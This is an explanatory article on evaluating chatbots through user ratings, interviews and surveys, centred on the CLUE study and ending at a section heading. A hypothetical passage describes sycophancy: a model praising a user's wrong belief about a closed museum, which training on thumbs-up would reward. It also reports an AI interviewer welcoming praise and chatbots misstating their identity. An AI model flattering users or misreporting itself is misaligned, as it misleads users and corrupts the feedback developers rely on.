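# Asking users to judge chatbot behaviour, and using their answers to evaluate models

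## What counts as a user judgement of a chatbot

A user judgement is an opinion of a chatbot's behaviour from someone who has used it. It can be as brief as a thumbs-up under one answer or as long as an interview. Companies that build chatbots collect these judgements to find faults and to choose between versions of a model. Academic researchers collect them to compare models from different companies, or to learn what people want from chatbots. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A second language model often conducts the interviews or sorts users' answers, so the model being judged is called the target model.

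An opinion counts as a user judgement only if the person giving it also had the conversation. Many evaluations rely on annotators, who read other people's transcripts and label what went wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, collected both annotators' labels and testers' perceptions of their own conversations in a pilot evaluation, ARIA 0.1, and kept the two separate. They can differ because annotators have time to look things up and users know what they wanted.

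### Benchmarks, and why developers also ask users

Most published comparisons of language models rest on benchmarks. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks and scores the answers by a set rule. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists some long-standing ones: MMLU, which has questions from 57 academic subjects; HumanEval, which runs the code a model writes against a set of tests; GSM8K, which has grade-school math word problems; and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that most benchmarks are public, so other people can rerun them and check the result. Benchmarks also need no human participants, so it is practical to repeat them on every new version of a model.

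The meaning of the score is less certain. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts a ruler, which measures length directly, with a benchmark, which is meant to capture an abstract quality that has no definite unit. Someone has to choose tasks to stand for "mathematical ability", and a model may do well on those tasks for reasons that have little to do with the ability. This concern is called construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing the benchmark is meant to measure. The same concern applies to user judgements, because a thumbs-up may reflect how helpful an answer was or how pleasant it was to read.

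Even a benchmark with high construct validity covers only part of what matters to users. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists the interface, the price, the rules on what the chatbot will discuss, and reliability over long use as other factors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, make a similar case for CLUE, their system in which a language model interviews people right after a chat. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave another reason for interviewing users when it introduced its own tool for doing so. It could already analyse what happened inside conversations, but Anthropic (2025) wrote that it also wanted to know what people did with Claude's output afterwards and how they felt about it, which meant asking them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a web page that invites comments on the institute's draft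 guidance, describes benchmarks as a common instrument that may be particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

### Four choices behind every judgement

A finding such as "most users were satisfied" means little unless the reader knows which users the researchers asked, when and how they asked them, and what they asked about.

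The people who judge a chatbot may be customers of a product, workers from an online marketplace who chat with a model for pay, or members of one profession. Only some of those asked will answer, and self-selection is the distortion that results when they differ from those who do not. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022) discuss this problem in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, for studies that prompt people several times a day to report how they feel. They expect volunteers for such studies to be more motivated, more at ease with electronic devices and less busy than people who decline, and they warn that researchers usually do not know in advance how this will bias the results. Open advertisements make the problem worse because nobody can count the people who saw the notice and ignored it. A survey inside a chatbot also misses people who have stopped using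 the product.

A developer can put a question on the screen during the chat, interview the user straight after it, or send a survey months later. An interview straight after the chat is called an in-the-moment interview, although the user is already recalling the chat from a few minutes earlier. A retrospective survey or interview covers past use in general, days or months afterwards.

The form of a user's answer affects how much detail it records. An explicit rating is a number, star or thumb that the user gives. In a pairwise vote, the user sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks one. If an evaluator wants numbers from free text or interviews, a person or a model has to read the words and assign an inferred score. Users also give implicit feedback, which is a sign of satisfaction or annoyance they show without being asked, such as rephrasing a request that went wrong. An explicit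 rating and an inferred score can measure different things even when they come from the same user in the same session, because the user did not choose the inferred score.

Forms of judgement also differ in how much of the conversation the developer receives with them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes asks users "How is Claude doing this session?" According to its documentation, Anthropic stores only the reply (1, 2, 3 or a dismissal) and no part of the conversation. A bug report filed from the same program includes the full conversation. The rating protects privacy and takes a second to give, but a developer who finds a run of low ratings cannot trace them to the answers that caused them. Bug reports make this possible, but they come only from users annoyed enough to file one.

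The last choice is what users are asked to judge. A thumbs up or down usually concerns one answer, and the Claude Code question concerns one session. Other questions concern a product as a whole, or AI in general. For one item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, people who use Claude at work estimate the percentage of their work they could fully delegate to it. Their estimates concern months of use and their own jobs as much as the model, so evaluators can learn little from them about whether a particular answer was good. Evaluators can just as easily make the reverse error of treating many thumbs up on single answers as proof that people are glad to have the product in their lives.

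### Structured, semi-structured and open interviews

Interviews vary in how much the interviewer plans beforehand. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods*, a guide for health researchers, places semi-structured interviews between structured ones, which amount to a questionnaire, and open ones, which resemble free conversation.

In a structured interview, every participant gets the same questions in the same order, often with a fixed list of answers. A typical question is "Did the chatbot understand your request?", with "yes", "partly" and "no" as the possible answers. Because the wording never varies, the researcher can count the answers and compare groups. However, participants can't report a complaint that fits none of the questions.

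An open interview might begin with "Tell me how that went" and follow up on whatever the user says. It suits the early stage of a study, when the researchers don't yet know what people care about. Two such interviews may share few topics, so counting answers across them is risky.

A semi-structured interviewer works from a guide, a list of topics with some suggested questions, but can change the order, skip a topic or pursue something unexpected. Most of the value comes from follow-up questions, which ask for a reason or an example behind an answer. If a user calls a chatbot's answer "a bit generic", the interviewer can ask which part was generic and what the user had hoped to read instead. An AI interviewer is a language model instructed to question people and adapt its questions to their replies. CLUE and Anthropic's tool both work this way.

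The freedom of a semi-structured interview makes its results harder to interpret as counts. Suppose 30 of 100 interviewees mention invented facts. If a structured interview asked everyone about the subject, 30% would be the share of all interviewees who reported the problem. In a semi-structured interview, the subject may never have come up with half of them, so 30 is a minimum. The health researchers' guide also advises against conducting semi-structured interviews in writing, because writing hampers the exchange, but CLUE and Anthropic's tool both conduct theirs in a chat window.

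### Why timing matters

Most of what psychologists know about the timing of questions comes from health and social surveys. *Retrospective and Concurrent Self-Reports* (Schwarz, 2007) reviews that research, and several separate findings support asking early.

One is forgetting. *Assessment of recall error in self-reported food consumption histories among adults*, a German study of what cafeteria customers remembered of their lunches, found that the odds of a participant failing to report a food they had paid for rose by about 8 percent with each additional day. People remember rare and important events better. Schwarz explains that frequent, similar events blend into a general picture of what usually happens, from which people can no longer pick out a single occasion. Someone who consults a chatbot six times a day can describe a typical chat in detail but has probably forgotten a particular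 one from two weeks ago.

When people can't remember something, they estimate, taking hints from the question. Schwarz and a colleague gave 60 patients of a German mental health clinic one of two answer scales for how often they had various symptoms. One scale ran from "never" to "more than twice a month", the other from "twice a month or less" to "several times a day". Of the patients given the first scale, 39 percent reported average frequencies above twice a month, compared with 62 percent of those given the second. The patients apparently took the middle of the scale to be normal and placed themselves around it. The same effect could influence answers to a survey question about how often a chatbot makes mistakes.

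Feelings are even harder to recall than events. Schwarz's main illustration is a study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, who had patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Two of the patients had similar worst moments, but one patient's procedure lasted more than twice as long and ended more gently. That patient went through more pain in total, yet a few minutes afterwards rated the whole experience as less painful than the other did. Later work has widely found that people judge a past experience largely by its peak and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. This seems likely to carry over to chatbots, in which case a long session of muddled answers that ends with a good one would get a better rating than it deserves. Interviewing users straight after the chat reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the effect appears within minutes.

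People fill the remaining gaps with what they believe. Students who took a study-skills course with no measurable benefit later remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had reported at the time, because they assumed that a course must help. Someone convinced that AI has made her faster may likewise remember her old pace as slower than it was.

Schwarz does not conclude that the earlier answer is always better, because people decide what to do next based on what they remember. The patient with the milder memory is more likely to return for another examination, whatever the minute-by-minute ratings were. A company that wants to predict which customers will renew may do well to ask late. Asking promptly also doesn't prevent people from misreading questions or wanting to look good. Stone and colleagues describe a small experiment in which researchers phoned people during the day to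 rate how they felt just then, and checked which period they had in mind. Of those given minimal training, 68 percent had considered the moment before the call, compared with 98 percent of those given thorough training.

If users are asked to judge an answer before they act on it, they may miss faults that only become apparent when they do.

### An invented example: the closed museum

In a hypothetical example, a woman asks a chatbot to plan a Saturday in a city she has never visited. The reply is fluent and well ordered, with walking times, a place for lunch, and an afternoon at a clock museum that closed permanently the previous winter. She likes the plan and doesn't check it.

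If she rates the answer, she will give it a thumbs-up. The developer will then have a record of one approval, for an answer containing an error she does not know about. Her approval is sincere and accurately reflects her impression of the plan.

A minute later, an AI interviewer takes over and gets more information from the user. She explains that the plan saved her an evening of searching and that she liked the walking times. When asked whether she trusts the details, she says she supposes so, since they were so specific. An evaluator now has her reasons, and a warning that she took detail for accuracy. She still thinks the museum is open. A model that converts her words into an inferred score for "met the user's need" would probably choose the top mark.

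A month later, she receives a survey about her use of AI for travel. By then she has gone to the museum and found the door locked. She may give 2 out of 5 if that was the low point of her day, or perhaps 4 if she found a good café nearby and the evening went well. This is the only one of the user judgements that can reflect the consequence of the chatbot's answer. But the survey covers AI and travel in general, she has since used another chatbot as well, and nothing links her rating to the sentence about the museum. Unless the survey has a comment box and she fills it in, the evaluator sees a middling rating without the reason for it.

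A factual benchmark checks a model's answers against an answer key. If it includes a question about this museum's opening hours and the key is up to date, the target model gets the question wrong and loses a point. That score doesn't depend on this woman's judgement or on whether the rest of the plan was good. If the benchmark has no such question, it doesn't detect the error. If the key was written before the winter, the model gains a point for the same claim that led her to visit when the museum was closed.

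In a similar task in the ARIA pilot, NIST's testers used a chatbot to plan a trip and then filled in a questionnaire. They rated the chatbot on a seven-point scale from "inaccurate" to "accurate", agreed or disagreed that it had given them travel information that was not factual, and said how likely they were to take the trip. A tester who has neither travelled nor looked anything up can report only an impression of accuracy. NIST also ran a fixed list of travel prompts through the applications and had annotators assess the dialogues. The prompts included how to get from Gaithersburg to Baltimore's Inner Harbor by public transport and how the advice changes if one friend uses a wheelchair.

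The chatbot in the invented case made a simple factual error. Suppose instead that the woman had written that she was sure the museum was open, and the model had praised her choice despite having information to the contrary. That would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. She would very likely still have given a thumbs up, and a developer who trained the next model to earn more of them would be rewarding the flattery.

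### Correlation and standard error

Evaluators usually compare judgements from many users, often using a correlation, which is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together. It is near 1 if models with higher benchmark scores also get higher user ratings, near 0 if there is no steady relation, and negative if ratings tend to fall as scores rise. The Spearman correlation uses only the rank order of the values.

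The standard error indicates how much an average would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with a new sample of the same size. For a simple random sample, it is the standard deviation of the individual ratings, a measure of their spread, divided by the square root of the number of people. If 200 users rate a chatbot from 1 to 5 and the standard deviation is 1 point, the standard error is 1/√200, or about 0.07. A second chatbot with the same number of users and the same spread has the same standard error. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.1, so a lead of 0.05 is no reason to call either chatbot better. Four times as many users would halve these standard errors but would not correct for self-selection, because the larger sample would still be made up of people who like to answer.

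## Interviewing users straight after a chat

Liu and colleagues built CLUE (Contextualized LLM-powered User Experience understanding) to interview people straight after they use a chatbot, and have used it with more than a thousand people. It pairs an AI interviewer with a second program that sorts and scores the answers. Trained researchers usually conduct in-depth interviews about a product, but these cost too much to repeat thousands of times. A language model can interview anyone at any hour, in the same browser where they have just used the product.

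### The participants and their chats

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. The study was open to workers in the United States who had used a chatbot before, had completed at least 1,000 tasks, and had a 99% approval rate from the people who hired them. Pay started at $4 and rose to $6 to attract more participants. The whole study took 25 minutes on average, so pay came to about $12 an hour.

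Each participant opened a chat page that resembled a commercial chatbot and talked about anything they liked for 10 to 15 minutes, though they could stop early. The system had picked one of six models at random: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek's V3 or DeepSeek's R1. The page did not name the model, which kept a company's reputation from influencing participants' judgements. Some participants asked the chatbot what it was, but the answer was not always true.

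The average chat had ten exchanges and touched on 6.6 topics, from travel destinations to programming. That is a new topic every exchange or two, which looks more like trying out a chatbot than using one to get something done.

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Liu and colleagues collected 1,989 sessions, each with a chat and an interview. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet remove sessions that were incomplete or had answers that made no sense or were written by another chatbot. This left 1,206 sessions, or 60.6%.

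On 120 sessions that the researchers had labelled by hand, the filter had a precision of 91% and a recall of 72%. They describe it as precise but lenient, which suggests that 91% of the sessions it flagged were poor and that it caught 72% of the poor ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 280 of the 1,206 remaining sessions would also be poor. Removing incomplete sessions may also have excluded some of the unhappiest users, because a person who finds a chatbot useless has a good reason to leave halfway.

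Most participants answered a voluntary questionnaire about themselves at the end. Of those who did, 58% were men, 88% were white and 73% were married. About 72% were between 21 and 39 years old, and 87% had at least a bachelor's degree, a far higher share than among American adults in general. Liu and colleagues warn that this group's opinions may not match those of chatbot users elsewhere. The recruitment rules may also have affected the answers, because workers keep a 99% approval rate by satisfying whoever pays them and may be slow to complain.

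### The interviewer's instructions

GPT-4o conducted every interview, including those with the 183 people who had just chatted with it. The researchers wrote a system prompt (instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins) rather than training it for the job, and gave it the transcript of the user's chat to read first.

The prompt instructs the model to act as a user experience researcher and to be friendly, concise and professional. The interviewer must not judge the chatbot, the user or the user's experience. The interview should last 10 to 15 minutes and contain 5 to 10 questions. The interviewer greets the user in one sentence, thanks them for taking part, and then asks one question at a time, waiting for each reply. If the user strays from the planned areas, the interviewer should gently steer the conversation back.

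The table lists these six areas and their coverage, meaning how often the interviewer raised each one in the interviews that the researchers checked by hand.

| Area | What the interviewer should find out | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| General | What the user thinks of the chatbot overall | 89.9% |
| Explicit rating | How satisfied the user is, from 1 to 5 | 83.5% |
| Improvements | What would make the chatbot better | 81.3% |
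| Understanding | Whether the chatbot understood the request | 79.8% |
| Meeting needs | Whether it met the user's needs or solved their problem | 69.5% |
| Credibility | Whether its information was coherent, factual and relevant | 37.3% |

The prompt also tells the interviewer to ask follow-up questions about how and why, especially after a bare yes or no, but no more than two for each main question. An earlier version encouraged several rounds of follow-ups, and Liu and colleagues found that the interviewer sometimes pressed people too much. They call the limit of two conservative and leave it to later research to find a better balance between thoroughness and the respondent's comfort.

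Users of other chatbots have complained about the same thing. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), a study of a chatbot that helps people rethink stressful situations, one participant said the follow-up questions had drawn out important information. Another disliked that every answer led to more questions, some of which they felt they had already answered. More follow-ups don't necessarily produce more insight either. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers, cites a user experience study in which GPT-4 drew out less detail than follow-ups people had written beforehand.

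A structured interview has no follow-up questions. In *Beyond Words* (2026), 49 people tried three voice assistants, and then another voice assistant asked them four fixed questions. One was "How was your experience with each voice assistant?" If someone replied "fine", the interviewer moved on without asking for more detail.

### How closely the interviewer followed the plan

Liu and colleagues checked the interviewer by labelling a sample of 120 sessions, and found average coverage of 73.6% across the six areas. They take this as evidence that a prompt is enough to turn a language model into an interviewer, with credibility as the one exception.

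In roughly six interviews out of ten, the interviewer, GPT-4o, never asked whether the chatbot's information was sound, so the lack of complaints about accuracy in those interviews is little evidence that the information was accurate. The paper doesn't explain this omission. GPT-4o may have skipped the question when it had few left, since it could ask at most ten and users had usually said something about the chatbot's quality by then.

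Coverage also depends on how it is measured. The CLUE figures are based on labels for the interviewer's questions. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), which presents a simulation environment for testing AI interviewers, counts a planned topic as covered only if the participant's responses address it directly. CLUE's coverage might well be lower by that rule, because asking about a topic would not count if the reply was irrelevant.

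The interviewer asked at least one follow-up in more than half of the sessions, and Liu and colleagues report an average of 1.3. In the remaining sessions it asked only its main questions, so those were close to structured interviews. The interviews lasted a little over eight minutes on average, which was shorter than planned. Users wrote about 88 words over nine exchanges, or fewer than ten words per reply. CLUE collected many reasons, but most are about a sentence long.

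The researchers also looked for mentions of the earlier chat, which they treat as a sign that the experience was still fresh. Users brought up the chat more than a third of the time. This is weak evidence of freshness, since a person interviewed a week later might mention the chat just as often. GPT-4o, the interviewer, brought up the chat less often than users did, which suggests that it made little use of the transcript. A human interviewer who had read the conversation could, for example, ask why the user changed the subject after the fourth answer.

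### What users said

Users were generous when the interviewer asked for a number, giving an average of 4.58 out of 5. Other studies find the same leniency. For example, in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), average ratings of whether answers had met expectations ranged from 6.05 to 6.42 out of 7. People's written comments were more mixed.

Much of the praise was for the chatbot's knowledge and understanding. One user had asked about wrestlers who had been out of the ring for 30 years and was pleased that the chatbot could identify them. Another had asked for jokes that don't translate well. The chatbot gave examples from five cultures and linked them to theories of humour from earlier in the conversation, and the user particularly praised that link.

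One user complained that "the bot talks too much", and another found the answers good but a bit verbose. These complaints are plausible, since the models wrote about 2,300 words in an average session and the users about 110. Liu and colleagues point out that the preference for short answers contradicts some earlier research. That research may have used a different kind of question, since a longer answer can look more thorough to someone comparing two side by side but still be tiresome to someone who has to read ten in a row.

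Users also said the chatbots handled complex topics poorly. One mentioned moments when the chatbot "struggled with more complex questions" or when they had needed nuanced advice. The same theme includes a user who felt the chatbot would be unable to respond if they wanted to talk about the election or the Los Angeles fires. This second comment is a guess about a conversation that never took place, so it is some evidence of the product's reputation but not a judgement of how the model behaved.

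When asked about credibility, one user said the chatbot explained why certain things were good "but nothing about the negatives". Another wanted specific examples and more recent developments. They were complaining about one-sided or thin answers, which readers can notice without looking anything up, and neither had caught the chatbot in a false statement.

When the interviewer asked about improvements, three requests came up repeatedly. Users wanted current information, and one suggested "live search to provide up to date information". They wanted pictures, for instance of the places the chatbot recommends to travellers. They also wanted answers that suited them personally, and one user thought the chatbot could provide these by asking its own questions. Some wanted it to keep better track of long conversations and to sound more natural.

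Participants had mixed opinions about seeing a model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, used in 233 of the 1,206 sessions, was the only one of the study's six models that wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the chat page showed this text to users. Some people enjoyed watching it: "I thought it was pretty interesting to be able to see its reasoning". Some asked for the feature, while others wanted to be able to turn it off. The interviews don't show which view is more common, because the interviewer had no planned question on the subject and most participants had never seen the feature.

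A written survey might have turned up much of this. Liu and colleagues gave a fixed survey to another group after the same kind of chat and received 154 valid responses. Their suggestions included current information, personalisation, better memory in long conversations and better handling of complex queries. The researchers judge the survey's topics less diverse and less comprehensive than the interviews'. But the interview group was nearly eight times as large, so it would probably have raised more topics even in a written survey.

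### Which requests later products have met

All six models are now old. The researchers accessed them through programming interfaces and used their own chat page, so participants judged each model without any search or image tools its maker offered elsewhere. Part of the criticism therefore never applied to the companies' own products.

Access to live information has since become common in chatbots. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), participants used a chatbot built into a web browser to plan a visit to a nearby city for the coming weekend, including transport, a museum and a restaurant. The chatbot suggested web pages, which participants could open and read. Chatbots can now work with images too. For *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people who regularly used chatbots for tasks that included image editing and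 search.

Researchers now vary displayed reasoning on purpose. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants told a chatbot about personal problems, one about a habit and one about their feelings. Depending on the group, the chatbot displayed thinking that emphasised emotional support, thinking that emphasised expertise, or no thinking, and participants answered questions afterwards. This design can show how the display affects people's opinions, whereas in CLUE, anyone who saw the reasoning was also talking to a different model from everyone else.

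Users of newer models still complain about the fit and length of replies. The best recent evidence comes from *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, another marketplace for paid participants. Each person used one of 20 models, without being told which, for two everyday tasks they chose themselves. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. As they chatted, participants wrote notes, which the chatbot could not see, on why they had sent each message and what they thought of each reply.

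A language model sorted the reactions into five types. Approval made up 72.2% of the reactions and partial satisfaction 3.4%. The most common objection, at 11.9%, was that the content was not relevant to the person's needs. Another 6.4% concerned the style of presentation and 6.1% the scope, for instance an answer that was too broad. In one example from Jin and colleagues, an inexperienced traveller asks for help preparing for a conference trip and receives a standard checklist. In a private note, the traveller calls the checklist generic and points out that it ignores the conference. CLUE's participants meant something similar when they asked for more personal answers.

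The share of approving reactions ranged from about 55% for the lowest-ranked model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, to 82% for the highest-ranked. GPT-OSS-120B also drew the largest share of objections about scope. These percentages can't show whether chatbots have improved since CLUE, because the two studies asked different people in different ways.

### What an immediate interview adds

The research on memory in the previous section gives good reasons to expect better answers from users who have just finished a chat, but CLUE does not test this. All participants were interviewed straight after their chat, so Liu and colleagues could not compare their answers with those of a group that had waited a week. No human interviewed any of the participants either. The study compared the interviews only with the written survey, which people also filled in straight after their chat, so the comparison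 can't show whether timing matters.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. They built a browser extension called BITE that detects when a user has asked a chatbot about something they are likely to act on, such as a trip, a purchase or a job application. When the conversation ends, BITE opens a small window where the user rates it on six qualities, including accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness. BITE then monitors for a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email after a chat about travel. When it detects one, it opens a second window where the user reports whether the chat influenced the decision and whether they would now rate the chat differently.

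Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants judged 71 of them again later. The two judgements differed most on trust and relevance, and most of the changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed their changes of mind to checking other sources or going back over their options, not to the passage of time.

This evidence is weak. The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045, so a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 22 if trust had not shifted. Participants rated six qualities, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a difference by chance. They also gave second ratings only to conversations with a detectable consequence. Still, the explanations people gave are plausible and, as in the museum example, concern things that users learn only after an immediate interview is over.

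Many of CLUE's participants probably had no plan when they started chatting. One told the interviewer that there had not really been any problems to solve. One of the six areas was whether the chatbot met the user's needs, and that question must have puzzled people who had come to chat for pay.

Jin and colleagues found that asking users for their reactions during the chat brings out objections that they would otherwise keep to themselves. Users' private notes contained about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in their messages to the chatbots. Three leading models also guessed users' reactions from the conversation, but their guesses matched the notes at an average of only 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers therefore have a good reason to ask users what they think. But people who know they will have to write down their reactions may behave differently. Jin and colleagues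 suggest that they might form more definite opinions because those are easier to put into words. An interview after the chat interferes less with the conversation, unless users know it is coming, and CLUE's consent form told them to expect questions.

Researchers still use a human moderator when they can afford one. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a test of an interface that flags manipulative tactics while a person chats with an AI model. The moderator stayed silent during a conversation of five to ten messages and noted moments to return to. The moderator then went back through the conversation with the participant, asking questions such as what they had thought the AI was doing at a given point. Asking about particular moments makes it harder for participants to answer with a general impression. In CLUE, GPT-4o had the transcript it needed to do the same, but its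 instructions asked for tailored questions without telling it to go through the chat.

### Friendly questions and facts that users can't check

Liu and colleagues published one full interview, with a person who had talked to the chatbot about a recent and rare winter storm in the American South. The interviewer, GPT-4o, is pleasant and readily welcomes positive answers. When the user calls the conversation informative and engaging, GPT-4o says it is glad to hear that and asks what made it so. When the user agrees that the chatbot understood the questions, GPT-4o replies "That's great to hear". Later it says it is glad that the information was "helpful and accurate".

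These remarks fit poorly with the instruction not to judge the user's experience, although the same prompt also asks for a welcoming and empowering tone. The user can tell from them which answers are welcome. In its first follow-up, GPT-4o asks only for the reasons behind the praise, where a neutral interviewer might have asked what had gone less well. Later, after the user gives a rating of 4.5, GPT-4o asks what would make it a perfect 5. Because this question implies that something could be improved, it draws out the only criticism in the interview, that the chatbot should sound less robotic.

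A single transcript can't show how often this happened, but researchers can now count it. *InterviewPlayground*, for example, uses a language model to label each of an interviewer's remarks for leading questions, unclear questions and expressions of support. The two chat windows in CLUE looked alike, which may have added to users' politeness, perhaps because some felt they were addressing their criticism directly to the chatbot.

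The interviewer also asks whether the chatbot provided "coherent, factual, and relevant information" about the storm, which is three questions in one. A user who found the information relevant but false, or true but badly organised, has no simple way to reply. This user answers that the chatbot was very relevant and factual, and doesn't mention coherence. The combination comes from GPT-4o's prompt, which lists the three qualities together as a single area. Better instructions might not have been enough to prevent it, though. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) told a version of GPT-4o to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns in which it asked anything still contained several questions.

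Splitting the question would still leave a harder problem with the word "factual". The storm was recent, so if the chatbot had no access to live information, as other participants' requests suggest, it could have known about the storm only from what the user typed. The user may have recognised true statements about winter weather or the area, or may have read their own account repeated fluently. We can't tell which from the transcript, because the interviewer accepted the answer and moved on to the rating.

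Sharma and colleagues found that users of later chatbots have the same difficulty, and they name verifiability as one of four barriers to giving chatbots useful feedback. An interviewer can't supply the missing knowledge, but it could ask whether the user had checked anything and how, a question that CLUE's instructions don't include.

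## How interview transcripts become scores and themes

The 1,206 CLUE interviews contain about 11,200 exchanges and roughly 107,000 words written by users. A researcher could read all of that in a few days, but sorting it consistently would take much longer. Anthropic gathered 80,508 interviews for a single study, too many for anyone to read. Both research groups therefore had language models do most of the analysis.

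Liu and colleagues' program, CLUE-Insighter, produces average scores for each target model and a list of themes that users raised. It consists mostly of short prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carries out several of the steps.

### From one answer to a theme

One of the prompts contains a sample answer that makes the process easy to follow. The user had asked a chatbot about supplements for strength training and then about vitamin B12, and said the chatbot had understood their questions and intentions very well. It had given an overview of popular supplements, then the chemical names of the injectable forms of B12.

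The filter for poor sessions runs first and discards every answer in the sessions it rejects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then sorts each remaining exchange between interviewer and user into one of the six planned areas, such as understanding or credibility, or into a leftover class for greetings and thanks. The supplements answer would go under understanding. The model is instructed to classify the interviewer's question, not the user's reply, so if someone answers a question about understanding by complaining about invented facts, the complaint counts towards the understanding score instead of the credibility score.

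A language model infers the scores for understanding, meeting needs, credibility and general opinion. It receives the question and the answer and returns a number from 1 to 3 without an explanation, or "NaN" (not a number) if it isn't confident. Liu and colleagues describe the three marks as bad, mediocre and good, but their published prompt gives only the two ends of the scale. The supplements answer would presumably get a 3. Because a language model may give different numbers on different runs, the researchers averaged five runs.

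Themes come from a separate process that discards far more. Simple rules remove stock phrases such as "nothing much" and any answer shorter than ten characters. A language model then drops the remaining bare yes-or-no replies and condenses the other answers into short statements. The supplements answer yields three statements, including "Strong intent recognition across different topics". About 27% of all answers remain after these steps. Some discarded answers contain an opinion, such as "yes it was fast", which the prompt gives as an example of an answer with no insight. The themes therefore come mainly from people who wrote at least a full sentence, whereas the scores also reflect users who gave shorter answers.

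To group the statements by meaning, the program uses an OpenAI model to convert each one into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that work like coordinates. Statements with similar meanings get similar coordinates, so a request for photos of tourist spots should be close to a request for answers with pictures, even if the two share few words.

In a space with 1,536 dimensions, most points are about equally far apart, which makes groups hard to detect. A method called UMAP reduces each statement's list to five numbers. It finds each statement's nearest neighbours (here, five) and searches for an arrangement in five dimensions that keeps them together. Another method, HDBSCAN, then finds crowded regions separated by emptier ones and treats each crowded region as a theme. Researchers don't have to choose the number of themes in advance, and isolated statements are not assigned to any theme.

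Liu and colleagues accepted clusters of as few as five statements. One answer can yield several statements, so a cluster may represent fewer than five people. They set the minimum at 15 when they grouped the users' chats by topic. A higher minimum generally gives fewer and broader themes, so the number of themes in such a study depends partly on the minimum the researchers choose.

Finally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet names and summarises each cluster from ten randomly chosen examples. A poor name can carry over into the findings. For example, one credibility theme is called "Limited Depth & Authenticity", and the paper reports that users questioned the models' authenticity, but the theme's two sample answers, the complaints about missing drawbacks and missing examples, don't mention it. Liu and colleagues advise readers to use the themes as a starting point for reading the transcripts, not as a replacement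 for them.

### What misfiled answers do to the counts

Liu and colleagues tested the sorting step against exchanges that people had labelled. For each area, they report precision (of the exchanges the model put in that area, the share that belong there) and recall (of the exchanges that belong there, the share the model found).

Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of labelled to true exchanges, which shows how far a count is off. This is because the number of correctly sorted exchanges equals both precision times the number the model labelled and recall times the true number. The last column of the table shows how well the inferred scores matched the order of the scores people gave by hand.

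| Area | Precision | Recall | Labelled ÷ true | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| Meeting needs | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Credibility | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| General | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Improvements | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.03 | not scored |
| Explicit rating | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 0.88 |

Out of 100 exchanges about credibility, the model finds 60 and adds about 10 that are about something else, for a total of about 70. Out of 100 about general opinion, it finds 98 and adds 40, for a total of 138. The raw counts therefore overstate how much the interviews dealt with general opinion and understate how much they dealt with credibility. GPT-4o also raised credibility in only 37% of interviews, which lowers its count further. If each of those interviews had one exchange on the subject, the model would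 find it in about 22% of all interviews.

The ratio can be near 1 even when some exchanges are sorted wrongly. For improvements, roughly as many exchanges were wrongly included as were missed, so the count is about right, but 12% of the included exchanges belong elsewhere.

A researcher can correct a count by multiplying it by precision and dividing by recall. If the program labels 600 exchanges as credibility, the best estimate of the true number is 600 × 0.86/0.60, or 860. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the hand-labelled sample, which was small. If the recall figure rests on 30 credibility exchanges, its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/30), or about 0.09. A true recall of 0.42 or 0.78 would then be compatible with the data, so the corrected count could be anywhere from about 660 to 1,230.

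The human labels are also open to dispute. Two annotators independently labelled a quarter of the sample, and their agreement on the areas had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. This correction for chance matters when one category dominates. If two people each put 90% of items in the same category at random, they will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa will be zero.

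Some of the areas are hard to tell apart. The sorting prompt has one class for questions about overall satisfaction, including explicit ratings, and another for questions about what users think of the chatbot in general. These two areas have the lowest precision. In the published interview about the winter storm, GPT-4o asks what made the conversation informative and engaging, and the human label for that question is "improvement". That label seems odd for a question about what the user liked, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been reasonable choices.

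### Why inferred scores were lower than explicit ratings

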